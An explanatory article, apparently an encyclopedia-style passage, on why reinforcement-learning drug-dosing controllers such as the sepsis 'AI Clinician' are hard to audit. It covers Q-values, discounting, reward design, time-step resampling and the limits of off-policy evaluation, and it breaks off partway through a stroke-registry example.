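# Why clinicians find learned dosing controllers hard to audit

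## What is a learned dosing controller, and what does it mean to audit one?

A learned dosing controller is a computer program that repeatedly recommends or gives doses of a drug as a patient's condition changes, using a rule that an algorithm has derived from data. The data are usually hospital records and sometimes simulated patients. Many insulin pumps, by contrast, run on dosing rules that engineers wrote line by line. Anyone checking whether a learned controller's doses are sound has to examine a rule that no person wrote. To audit a controller is to examine whether its doses are justified and safe. This can happen before the controller is used, during use or after a patient has been harmed.

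Much of the research concerns intensive care, where monitors and laboratories produce dense records. In *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, Liu, See and colleagues (2020) found 21 studies published between 2010 and 2019, 16 of them on drug dosing. The most prominent system doses fluids and vasopressors in sepsis.

### Dosing as a repeated decision

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by a faulty response to infection. Blood pressure often falls, and doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and, if those are not enough, a vasopressor, a drug such as norepinephrine that narrows the blood vessels. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, describe the traditional routine, in which doctors aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, give at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight, and start a vasopressor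 if shock persists. They add that a single pressure target no longer looks right for every patient, and that the balance between fluid and vasopressor is still debated.

Suppose a patient with pneumonia arrives with a blood pressure of 55. At eight in the morning the doctor orders a litre of fluid. By noon the pressure is 60 but the patient needs more oxygen, perhaps because fluid is collecting in the lungs, so the doctor starts norepinephrine and holds back a second litre. At four the pressure is 68, and the doctor has to decide whether to lower the norepinephrine or leave it. The morning's fluid affected the noon decision, which in turn affected the one at four. The doctor won't know for days or weeks whether the patient survives, and no single dose will account for the outcome.

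Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods for problems like this. The *state* is the patient's recorded condition at one moment, and the *action* is the dose chosen. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, and the goal is to maximize the total reward over the whole course. A *policy* is the rule that maps each state to a dose. Liu and colleagues compare it to a clinical protocol, but one that can use more detail about the individual patient.

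The *Q-value* connects a dose given now with an outcome that arrives much later. It is the total future reward expected if the patient in state s receives dose a now and the policy sets every dose after that:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards after each step, and E is the average over the courses the illness might take. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Once the Q-values are known, the policy is to choose the dose a with the highest Q(s, a) in state s.

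The best-known sepsis system assigns a reward of +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies, with no intermediate rewards. If we ignore discounting, a dose after which a share p of patients survive has a Q-value of 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 100. A Q-value of 60 therefore corresponds to an estimated survival of 80%, and a Q-value of 64 for another dose corresponds to 82%. The Q-value forecasts survival but doesn't describe the patient's lungs, kidneys or blood vessels.

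### How the AI Clinician was built

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented the AI Clinician as a way to learn better treatment from the mostly imperfect decisions in past records. Most later studies with clinicians use this system, so it helps to understand how it was built, step by step.

The team took 17,083 intensive care admissions of adults with sepsis from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston teaching hospital, and set aside a second American database of 79,073 admissions for testing. For each patient they extracted 48 variables, including age, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and treatments, over up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis.

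They then cut each record into 4-hour steps, averaging measurements such as heart rate and adding up quantities such as urine output within each step. The treatment for the step was the total volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) conceded in a later reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, that four hours is coarse, and called it an initial trade-off between the data available and the ability to follow acute changes. Such steps can distort the record considerably. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) cut the records of intensive care patients on insulin infusions into steps of one to four hours. In more than 70% of the cases where an abnormal glucose reading had preceded a matching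 change of insulin, the processed record reversed the order, as if the change had led to the reading.

The team then defined the states using k-means clustering. They put the variables on comparable scales and treated each 4-hour record as a point in a space with one dimension per variable. K-means places a fixed number of centres among the points, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving. The team chose 750 centres. With many more, some groups would have held too few patients to learn from. They added two states, one for death and one for discharge.

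They divided fluid and vasopressor doses into five levels each, giving 25 possible actions. The lowest level of each was no drug, and the other four were quartiles of the nonzero doses clinicians had given. A recommendation is therefore a pair of dose ranges, one for fluid and one for vasopressor, with the median dose in each range as the suggested figure.

The team estimated the probability of each transition by counting. If 200 patients in one group had received a certain dose combination and 30 of them were in a certain other group four hours later, the estimated probability of that transition would be 0.15. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the program could choose only among doses with some *support*, meaning recorded cases in which clinicians gave that dose to patients in that group. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues reported that in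 513 of the 750 groups, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the recommended dose, and they offered this as evidence of caution. In the other 237 groups, nearly a third of the total, clinicians had given the recommended dose in at most 5% of the recorded decisions.

The last step, policy iteration, starts with a random dose for each group and uses the transition probabilities to calculate the expected reward of that policy. The algorithm then switches each group to the dose with the highest Q-value, recalculates, and repeats until no switch improves the expected reward. The team ran the whole procedure on 500 different clusterings of the same records. The 750 groups in the final system come from the version that scored best on a cautious estimate of its performance, which other researchers have since disputed.

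The result is a table with a row for each of the 750 centres. For a new patient, the program finds the nearest centre, goes to its row and picks the combination with the highest value. The AI Clinician contains no neural network, although people often discuss it alongside systems that do. An auditor could print the table and check it row by row.

The rows are hard to interpret, however, because each one stands for a region in a space of dozens of variables and has no clinical name. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the system on newer records and trained a separate classifier for each of the 750 groups just to describe which measurements set its patients apart. Each recommendation also depends only on the patient's current row. Habli and colleagues point out that the system could therefore recommend sudden changes in vasopressor dose, against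 usual practice, when a patient moves from one group to another.

### What a deep Q-network replaces

A deep Q-network replaces both the groups and the table with a neural network of several layers. The network takes the patient's measurements directly and outputs 25 Q-values, one for each combination of doses. The controller picks the combination with the highest Q-value. A policy computed this way is called a *deep policy*.

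Training works on one recorded step at a time. Each step consists of a state s, the dose a the clinician gave, the reward r, and the next state s′. The algorithm computes a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best dose available next. It then adjusts the network's weights slightly to move Q(s, a) towards the target. After many passes through the records, the Q-values become roughly consistent with one another, and those for earlier doses reflect the reward at the end of each patient's course.

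*Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) applied deep RL to sepsis a year before the AI Clinician appeared, and two of its researchers also worked on the AI Clinician. The approach is attractive because two patients who would share a row in the table can receive different doses based on small differences in their measurements. But the auditor no longer has rows to inspect. The network also produces 25 Q-values for any input, including values for doses that no clinician in the records gave to such a patient, and these can be badly wrong.

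Both designs are now historical, and much of the later work tries to limit that last problem. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of RL from health records, published between 2016 and 2026. The studies from 2025 and 2026 include controllers for sepsis treatment, glucose after heart surgery, loop diuretics in patients with acute breathlessness, and when to start vasopressin (a second vasopressor) in septic shock. Several use conservative or batch-constrained Q-learning, which lower the estimated value of doses with little support in the data or exclude them. The glucose controller combines conservative Q-learning with a distributional method, which estimates the spread of possible outcomes as well as their average. A 2025 study of cholesterol treatment still used policy iteration, an older technique. Other recent work stays closer to what clinicians did. *Smart Imitator* (2025) describes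 policies that learn from imperfect clinical decisions, with 25 dose combinations for sepsis and 20 for diabetes.

Only three of the 50 studies included a trial in people. Of the rest, 45 tested their policy only on past records and two used a simulator. Just one of the three studies with a trial, on insulin for type 2 diabetes, concerned a drug dose. The other two dealt with brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease and a digital programme for incontinence after prostate surgery.

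### Who gives the dose, and who wrote the rule

A controller can provide *decision support*, where it recommends a dose and a clinician decides whether to give it, or run in a *closed loop*, where it gives doses without a clinician approving each one. The difference matters for an audit because a closed loop removes the person who might have caught a bad dose. The AI Clinician is a decision support tool, and in 2019 its developers wrote that it was "nowhere near ready" for closed-loop use.

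Whether the rule is learned or hand-designed is a separate matter. Many insulin pumps suggest a mealtime dose by a formula, and the wearer confirms it:

dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − insulin still active

For a meal with 60 g of carbohydrate, a ratio of 10 g per unit, a glucose of 180 mg/dL, a target of 120, a correction factor of 30 and one unit still active, the formula gives 6 + 2 − 1, or 7 units. The formula can be wrong for a given person, but if that person's glucose drops too far after lunch, an engineer can list the possible causes: the ratio, the correction factor, the estimate of active insulin or the carbohydrate count. Each is a single number with a clear meaning, and the engineer can work out beforehand what changing it will do. Habli and colleagues observe that developers have traditionally defined critical medical software,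 including that in infusion pumps, with this kind of precision so that it behaves predictably. A deep policy, by contrast, has thousands of weights or more, and no single weight represents a patient's sensitivity to norepinephrine.

### Three audit questions

People who call for learned controllers to be open to audit can have quite different tasks in mind.

The clinician at the bedside wants to know whether this dose is right for this patient, and has minutes to find out. The controller often lacks the useful evidence. Habli and colleagues give the example of fluid lost through skin and breath, which no electronic record captures. A controller working from incomplete figures may recommend more fluid for a patient who the clinician can see already has too much. A clinician may also ignore a wildly abnormal blood result as a probable sampling error, while the program treats it as accurate.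 Habli and colleagues also point out that the recommendation adds little if clinicians work out their own answer every time, but that they are accepting it blindly if they don't.

The developer's safety engineers, and then the regulators and hospitals that have to approve the system, must judge whether *the policy is safe across patients*. They usually rely on a safety case, a document that argues from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. They have to consider how the policy behaves over the whole range of patients it will be used for, including rare ones, so one sensible dose proves little and one odd dose doesn't necessarily rule the policy out. Decision support is harder for the engineers to assure because they must assess the program together with the clinician who reads its advice.

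After an injury or a death, the patient's family and the hospital's investigators ask *what went wrong*. They need to reconstruct one past decision: the data the controller received, the dose it recommended, the dose the patient received and the reasons for any difference. They also want to know who should be held responsible. Habli and colleagues, who discuss moral rather than legal accountability, apply two traditional conditions for responsibility, control over a decision and sufficient understanding of it. They conclude that neither the clinician nor the developer nor the safety engineer robustly meets both.

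Evidence that serves one of these purposes can be useless for another. The 2018 paper described the AI Clinician's decisions as clinically interpretable, partly because an analysis showed that the variables that best predicted its use of each drug were mostly sensible. When critics objected, the developers defended the analysis as a way to compare the system with doctors in general, but agreed that it does not make a decision about an individual patient interpretable. The analysis might therefore be useful to a safety engineer, but not to a doctor deciding how to treat a particular patient.

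Part of the trouble is that people often use three terms interchangeably. *Interpretability* means that a person can follow the policy itself from the patient's state to the dose. An *explanation* is an account of why the policy produced a dose, often generated by a second program. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) describes the purpose of an explanation as justifying or motivating a recommendation to experts. *Transparency* is openness about how a system was made, including its code, data, design choices and test results. The AI Clinician's developers published their code and data queries, which makes the system fairly transparent. Even if a developer did the same for a deep policy and published every weight, a clinician would still be unable to follow it from a blood pressure to a dose.

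## Why can a clinician not read the reason for a dose off the network?

The weights of a deep policy fully determine each dose, but the clinical reasons for the dose are lost at several stages, and some reasons are lost before the network receives any data.

At noon, the pneumonia patient from the previous section has a blood pressure of 60 and a growing need for oxygen. Suppose the hospital runs a deep policy like the one Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained on records of 18,377 intensive care stays. The screen shows a low dose of norepinephrine and no fluid, and the doctor wants to know why.

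### Measurements without names

The program starts from 38 numbers for each time step. Of these, 33 change over time, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and five describe the patient or the setting.

A network processes a patient's measurements in layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Suppose one unit has a weight of 0.5 for lactate, which rises in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, and −0.5 for blood pressure, both measured in standard deviations from the average. A patient with average pressure and lactate two standard deviations high produces a value of 1. So does a patient with average lactate and pressure two standard deviations low. A doctor would call these different problems, but the next layer receives a 1 from this unit in both cases. Other units may separate the two patients,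 but they also mix measurements, and the next layer combines their outputs again. Training might happen to produce a unit that tracks something like fluid overload, but nothing in the network would identify it as such.

In Sun and Tang's design, a recurrent network also condenses the patient's history into a summary of 128 numbers, which it updates at each step. At noon, it combines the new measurements with the previous summary and the dose given since then. Sun and Tang trained the network so that the summary could be used to reconstruct the current measurements and predict the next ones. The litre of fluid from the morning influences the summary but has no entry of its own, so the doctor can't look up whether the policy took it into account.

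The dose can change a great deal depending on what goes into the summary and how. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, varied the design of an earlier deep sepsis policy one choice at a time. When they left earlier doses out of the history, the policy recommended some vasopressor at every time point. When they swapped one standard type of recurrent network for another, the policy recommended fluids much more often. They found no clinical or statistical argument for preferring either type.

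### A value that includes later doses

A second network turns the 128 numbers into the 25 Q-values. The Q-value for norepinephrine also covers the later doses, so the doctor can't read it as a forecast of what norepinephrine alone will do. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* that the optimal Q-value is based on the best policy choosing all of those later doses. Norepinephrine at noon may score well only because the policy would follow it with fluid at four. If the evening doctor would choose differently, the Q-value describes a course of treatment that the patient won't receive. The network outputs only the total, with no breakdown by dose.

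The total also depends on the discount factor. In an invented case, the reward is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise, and the program counts it when the patient's record ends. With fluids, the forecast chance of survival is 0.82, and the reward comes six steps later. With a vasopressor, the chance is 0.80, and the reward comes two steps later.

| | Discount factor 1 | Discount factor 0.99 |
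|---|---|---|
| Fluids | 0.82 | 0.82 × 0.99⁶ = 0.772 |
| Vasopressor | 0.80 | 0.80 × 0.99² = 0.784 |

The controller recommends fluids with a factor of 1 and the vasopressor with a factor of 0.99. The patient and both survival forecasts are the same in each case, so no measurement of the patient explains the change. The recommendation switches at a factor of about 0.994, so a truthful answer to the doctor's question would be that the developers chose 0.99 rather than 0.995. The doctor might also mistake 0.784 for a 78.4% chance of survival.

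Developers have reasons to discount future rewards. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (Nanayakkara, 2022) notes that the method's mathematical guarantees require discounting, but that it also makes the values opaque. Tang and colleagues chose a discount factor of 0.99 so that late deaths would count nearly as much as early ones. The difference is small over a few steps, but four extra steps still lower a value by about 4%, which is enough to reverse a close choice.

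The length of a step also affects the values. If the steps in the example last four hours, the rewards arrive after 24 and 8 hours. If the same periods are divided into hourly steps and the discount factor stays at 0.99, the values become 0.644 for fluids and 0.738 for the vasopressor. Sun and Tang trained their policies with a factor of 0.99 but evaluated them with a factor of 1. In the example, the vasopressor would have the higher value in training, but fluids would have the higher value in evaluation.

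Nanayakkara instead proposes a Q-value that a clinician can read as the probability that the patient survives the intensive care stay if given this dose now and the best doses afterward. The calculation replaces the fixed discount with the estimated chance of surviving each step. He compared this method with the usual one on records of 18,472 patients with sepsis. The usual method's median value was above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, even in the last 24 hours before death. The survival version was much better at separating patients who died from those who lived. But it still assumes that the best doses will follow, and it relies on another network to estimate the risk of death.

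### A reward that the developers chose

A Q-value forecasts reward, so the reason for a dose includes whatever the developers decided to reward. Sun and Tang reward survival alone. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes others who add points at each step for improvements in lactate and in the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure. The choice affects the doses. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) found that rewarding quick correction of blood pressure and circulation gave policies closer to what clinicians do than rewarding survival did.

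Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) tested what happens when the reward leaves out something important. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, they used records of 47,144 intensive care stays to train two policies that set hourly doses of opioids and three kinds of sedative, including propofol. The policies had the same design and training data but different rewards. One reward penalised only the pain that patients reported, while the other also penalised death up to 30 days after discharge, with ten times the weight.

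Romero-Hernández and Camara evaluated the policies without giving their doses to patients. They scored how closely clinicians' doses had matched each policy's in the fifth of stays kept out of training, then correlated the scores with deaths. For the pain-only policy the correlation was 0.119, so patients died slightly more often when their clinicians had dosed as that policy would. For the policy that also counted deaths it was −0.316. Closer agreement with either policy was associated with less pain. The policies differed mainly for patients with many other illnesses, for whom the pain-only policy recommended more opioid and less propofol and the other policy did the reverse.

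These modest correlations in past records don't show that the pain-only policy would harm anyone. Doctors often give more opioids to patients who are already dying, which could produce the same pattern. The second policy had learned from records of who died, so its doses would tend to resemble those of survivors even if the doses made no difference. Still, a doctor auditing the pain-only policy could miss that it ignores survival. Its Q-values forecast only pain, and a screen could display them accurately without revealing that limitation.

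In the study, neither policy received the patients' diagnoses, yet both responded to how many other illnesses a patient had. Romero-Hernández and Camara conclude that both had learned some stand-in for those illnesses from the patient's history. An auditor looking for it would have to search a summary made up of 64 unlabelled numbers.

Some developers now have a network learn the reward too. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, argue that hand-made rewards are too sensitive to small design choices. They have a language model read each patient's discharge summary and grade the course of the illness from 1 to 5. A network then learns to give the better of two graded courses a higher total reward, and the dosing policy learns from that network. In past records, the resulting policy was associated with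 more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock, with mortality similar to that of policies trained on survival. The learned reward may well capture more of what clinicians care about, but an auditor who asks why a dose scored highly now has to interpret both the policy network and the reward network, which was trained on a language model's grades.

### Dose ranges, time steps and near-ties

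The policy can choose only among the dose levels its developers defined. In Sun and Tang's system, which uses four-hour steps, the second-highest fluid level runs from one litre to just under two. The policy treats every amount in that range as the same action, so it contains no reason for preferring one litre to 1.9. That difference matters for a patient whose lungs are filling with fluid, and clinicians shown such systems have complained about ranges like this.

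Dividing records into fixed time steps removes the reasons for doses from the data. This happened in the insulin records where Frost and colleagues found cause and effect reversed. The median delay between a high glucose reading and an increase in insulin was only 14 minutes, so both usually fell into the same step. Examining a network trained on the processed records therefore cannot recover the original reason for a dose.

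Frost and colleagues then ran a simulated trial to see whether this makes policies less safe. They used 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes from a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. A competent but imperfect program, standing in for a clinician, dosed insulin at irregular intervals of ten minutes to two hours. The team trained three algorithms on the original record and on versions divided into regular steps of ten minutes, two hours and four hours. They repeated each combination of algorithm and record 50 times and tested every policy on six patients not used in training. The score combined glucose control with heavy penalties for extreme readings.

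On the untouched record, the two RL algorithms learned policies that clearly beat the original program, while the third algorithm only imitated it. Every algorithm trained on four-hour steps did worse than the program it had learned from, and up to 60% worse than its counterpart trained on the untouched record. The usual safety check did not reveal the problem, because performance estimates from the two-hour and four-hour records alone were 1.5 to 3 times better than what the policies achieved. Of the 50 studies the team reviewed, 43 had resampled their data in a similar way.

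The size of the effect may not carry over to sepsis. The simulator drew its decision times at random, whereas a real doctor comes back sooner when a patient gets worse. The policies in the simulator also used only a few measurements. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on real sepsis records and found smaller differences. Policies trained on one-hour and two-hour steps were the most stable, but four-hour policies often scored about as well. However, they could only estimate performance from resampled records, and Frost and colleagues found that kind of estimate too optimistic.

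More information is lost at the last step, when the screen displays only one dose. In the invented example, the two best options scored 0.784 and 0.772, but the doctor would see only "vasopressor". Tang and colleagues built a sepsis policy that instead returns every dose within a chosen margin of the best. With a margin of 5%, half of the patient states had more than one such dose. In some states, very high doses of both drugs were rated nearly equal to giving neither. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients may have been so ill that outcomes were similar with aggressive treatment and with none. A doctor would want to know about such a near-tie before starting a high dose of norepinephrine. Their model was a simple linear one, so near-ties arise from the treatment problem and not only from deep networks. A display can show these near-ties, and Liu, Greenstein and colleagues likewise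 give clinicians a range of acceptable doses.

When several doses have nearly the same estimated value, chance can determine which one the controller recommends. Training starts from random weights. Lu and colleagues trained the same design on the same data from several different sets of starting weights, and the resulting policies had similar estimated values but recommended noticeably different patterns of vasopressor doses. They concluded that the algorithm provided no way to determine which policy was better. Their 2020 design lacked newer safeguards that keep a policy close to what clinicians did, which probably reduce the variation. Even so, a controller may recommend a particular dose partly because of the random weights its training started from.

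### Are doctors any easier to read?

Defenders of learned controllers can reply that doctors are opaque too. No one can trace a dose through a doctor's brain, and the reasons a doctor gives may be rationalisations made afterwards. Researchers have even had to infer doctors' aims from their recorded decisions. Liu and colleagues describe a study of propofol dosing that did this with inverse RL, which looks for the reward that would explain those decisions. The study suggested that clinicians paid more attention to the stability of the heart and breathing than to oxygen levels. Inverse RL usually assumes that clinicians act close to optimally, but Tan and colleagues point out that differences in expertise and local protocols often break that assumption.

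But suppose the doctor at noon asks a colleague why she would start norepinephrine, and she answers that the lungs are filling and the morning's litre barely moved the pressure. He can listen to the chest and look at the fluid chart. He can ask what would change her mind, and she might say she would give fluid if the pressure rose when they lifted the patient's legs, a quick bedside test. He can tell her that the patient has been sweating heavily all night, and she can reconsider. Her answer is useful even if it is a poor account of how she reached her decision, because he can check its claims about the patient.

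The network outputs a dose but no reason for it. An engineer can change the blood pressure in the input and see whether the dose changes, but that doesn't show why the change should matter for this patient. The network also has no input for whether the patient is sweating. A developer could add a chatbot that answers the clinician's questions in fluent English, but the chatbot would be a separate program, and its answers might not match how the network calculated the dose.

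The reply is a good answer to anyone who insists on following every internal step before trusting a controller, because hospitals don't ask that of doctors. They rely on training, examinations, supervised practice and results. The network is easier to examine than a doctor in one respect, because it gives the same dose for the same inputs and an engineer can run it on thousands of altered patient cases overnight, while nobody can give a doctor the same case twice without the doctor remembering the first time. This kind of testing helps a safety engineer much more than it helps a doctor at the bedside.

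## Why is there no known correct dose to check the controller against?

No later test can settle whether a dose was right, because nobody can observe how the same patient would have done on a different treatment. Suppose a doctor gives norepinephrine at noon and the patient goes home two weeks later. With a second litre of fluid instead, the patient might have gone home sooner, gone home later, or died. Neither survival nor death would prove whether norepinephrine was the right choice. By contrast, researchers can grade a program that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, because a later scan or a laboratory culture often settles whether the patient had the disease.

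The doctor's own dose can't be assumed correct, because the best treatment for sepsis is still debated. Komorowski and colleagues point to evidence that usual fluid and vasopressor dosing harms some patients. A randomised trial can show which of two strategies works better on average, but it doesn't identify the right dose for a particular patient at a particular time. Developers therefore try to estimate from hospital records what would have happened if the patients had received the controller's doses.

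### Why recorded outcomes mislead

Comparing patients who received a drug with patients who didn't can give a misleading picture of the drug's effect. In the invented example below, norepinephrine lowers the death rate among both moderately and gravely ill patients, but doctors give it mostly to the gravely ill.

| | Given norepinephrine | Not given norepinephrine |
|---|---|---|
| Gravely ill | 160 of 400 die (40%) | 50 of 100 die (50%) |
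| Moderately ill | 8 of 100 die (8%) | 40 of 400 die (10%) |
| All patients | 168 of 500 die (34%) | 90 of 500 die (18%) |

When the two groups are combined, treated patients die almost twice as often as untreated patients, although the drug helps both groups. This is *confounding by severity*, which occurs when how ill patients are affects both the treatment they get and their chance of dying. An algorithm can compare similarly ill patients if the record contains the signs that distinguish the gravely ill. But if doctors judged severity partly by mottled skin or confusion, and nobody entered those signs as data, the algorithm has only the combined figures in the bottom row. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, calls this the core problem of learning from intensive care records.

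Doctors also change doses for reasons unrelated to blood pressure or lactate. When a family and a medical team agree to stop life-sustaining treatment, the team turns off the vasopressor and the patient dies soon afterwards. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) cites studies in which the share of intensive care deaths that followed withdrawal of treatment ranged from 0% to 84%. The records have no label showing whether the vasopressor was stopped for this reason or because the patient had recovered enough to do without it. An algorithm that imitates the records could therefore learn to lower the dose as a patient gets worse. According to the paper, mean squared error, a standard measure of how far a model's outputs are from the recorded values, does not detect this mimicry.

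Confounding by severity makes vasopressors look harmful, while their withdrawal before death makes stopping them look harmful, so the two problems can bias an estimate in opposite directions. An auditor therefore can't assume that the estimate understates a drug's benefit and adjust for it.

A third problem is that some treatments are too rare in the data to evaluate reliably. If only three patients in some state ever received a high dose of both drugs, and all survived, the estimated survival for that dose is 100%. An algorithm that searches for the highest value will tend to pick such flukes. Zhao warns that a policy may recommend rare treatments where the data support them least. Newer algorithms penalise rarely used doses, but Zhao notes that this can't correct a confounded comparison.

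### Scoring a policy on other doctors' patients

*Off-policy evaluation* uses records of patients treated under one policy to estimate how a new policy would perform. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman et al., 2018) explains the task using sepsis dosing at four-hour intervals. The records reflect the *behaviour policy*, the way clinicians dosed at the time.

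The AI Clinician's published score came from a method called weighted importance sampling. It gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to dose as the new policy would. At each time step, the developer takes the probability that the new policy would give the recorded dose and divides it by the probability that clinicians would. The product of these ratios over all steps is the patient's weight:

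wᵢ = [π(a₁|s₁) ÷ μ(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) ÷ μ(a₂|s₂)] × …

Here π is the new policy and μ the behaviour policy. The estimated value of the new policy is the weighted mean of the patients' outcomes G:

V = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Suppose the new policy would give a patient's first recorded dose 90% of the time and clinicians would give it 30% of the time, a ratio of 3. If the figures for the second dose are 20% and 40%, the ratio is 0.5, and the patient's weight after two steps is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

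The clinicians' probabilities are also estimates, and their errors multiply. If clinicians give a certain dose 30% of the time and the developer's model estimates 25%, the weight is almost nine times too large after 12 such steps.

A few patients can end up with most of the weight. The *effective sample size* measures how many equally weighted patients would carry the same information:

effective sample size = (w₁ + w₂ + …)² ÷ (w₁² + w₂² + …)

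The effective sample size is 100 when 100 patients have equal weight. If one patient has a weight of 100 and the other 99 each have a weight of 1, it drops to 3.9.

Many learned policies always pick one dose for a given state and give every other dose a probability of 0, so a single disagreement with the recorded treatment reduces a patient's weight to zero. Only patients whose doctors matched the policy at every step count. The table shows how many of 17,000 patients, roughly the number in the AI Clinician's training database, would remain over 48 hours of four-hour steps. It assumes that agreement at each step is independent of agreement at the others.

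| Agreement at each step | Chance of matching at all 12 steps | Expected matches among 17,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3¹² = 0.00005% | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.5¹² = 0.02% | 4 |
| 80% | 0.8¹² = 6.9% | about 1,170 |
| 90% | 0.9¹² = 28% | about 4,800 |

At 30% agreement, a developer would need well over a million patients to expect one match. Shorter steps would keep more of the order of events in the record, but they would also create more chances for disagreement. With 48 hourly steps and 80% agreement, the expected number of matches is 0.4.

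Real decisions aren't independent, so more patients match throughout than the table suggests. A patient on norepinephrine at noon, for example, is usually still on it at four. But the extra matches are likely to be patients whose treatment was simple, such as those who needed no vasopressor for two days. Most patients whose doses changed every few hours drop out, and they are the ones doctors would most want advice about.

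The policies that are easiest to evaluate are those closest to current practice. Volkers, Smit and Krijthe, in *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation*, write that a large gap between a learned policy for ventilator settings and what clinicians did limits how far importance sampling can be trusted. They use the effective sample size to assess this. A hospital would adopt a controller hoping to improve on current practice, which requires the controller to differ from it, but the records contain the least evidence about the controller where the two differ most.

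### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues reported that the value of the AI Clinician's treatments was "on average reliably higher" than that of doctors'. They added that in their second database, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the system's recommendations.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that, oddly, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the system in the developers' published results. Taken at face value, this result means that patients with sepsis would do better with neither treatment.

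Jeter and colleagues blamed the evaluation method. When a very ill patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors. If the AI Clinician would have dosed that patient differently, the death has almost no effect on its score. The system could therefore score well by recommending different doses from those doctors gave in the hardest cases. They also disputed the finding about matched doses. A patient who received 800 mL more fluid than the system recommended may have been sicker to begin with, which would explain the higher mortality even if the fluid did no harm.

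They then built their own version with one-hour steps, using data from 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. The best policy scored 40, equivalent to 30% mortality in a group where 40% had died. But in a plot of one patient's treatment, the policy recommended neither drug during several hours when blood pressure was below 65 mmHg.

Komorowski and colleagues replied a month later. They said the zero-drug result came from selection, because the method discards everyone who received a drug and so scores that policy only on the healthiest patients. They argued that this couldn't explain the AI Clinician's score, because on average the system recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and a much narrower group of patients, and had picked out a single case.

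Their reply is convincing about the re-creation, which can't show how the original system behaves. It also answers the charge that the AI Clinician scored well simply by withholding treatment, but it doesn't rule out less obvious selection bias. Patients within one of the 750 groups can still differ in how ill they are. If doctors gave the recommended low dose of vasopressor mainly to the healthier ones, the method would count their survival as an effect of the dose.

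As another check, the developers used their table of transition probabilities to simulate 2.5 million patients, dosed as doctors had dosed real ones. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, against an actual 22.5%. This supports the table for the doses that doctors usually gave, but the dispute is about the other doses.

Neither side could establish what the patient with low blood pressure should have received. The developers pointed out that the treating doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor. The developers called this very unusual and suspected that something not recorded in the data explained it. If so, the policy may have been right not to act, or it may have made a dangerous error that happened to match the doctors' decision.

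### Apparent gains in a stroke registry

Other evaluation methods avoid discarding so many patients. *Fitted Q evaluation* trains a second model to predict the total reward under a fixed policy. This model is trained like the deep Q-network described earlier, except that the target uses the value of the policy's next dose instead of the highest value available. The method uses every record, but the model has to extrapolate for doses that doctors rarely gave. A *doubly robust* estimate combines such a model with importance weights, using the weighted outcomes of real patients to correct the model's predictions.

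Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, examined how far such estimates can be trusted. He used a registry of stroke patients from 20 South Korean hospitals and restricted the main analysis to 44,894 patients admitted after national guidelines changed in 2018. The policies chose among six combinations of clot-preventing and cholesterol-lowering drugs at two points in each patient's care. Rhee tested five families of algorithms and 14 reward designs, but not every pairing of the two.

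Importance sampling failed even with only two decisions per patient, so long sequences of decisions are not the only cause of such failures. For the main policy, the effective sample size was 93.6 patients, or 0.21% of the total, below a common minimum of 10%. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. Doctors had prescribed one of the six options to 59% of patients and another to under 2%, so there was very little data on some choices.

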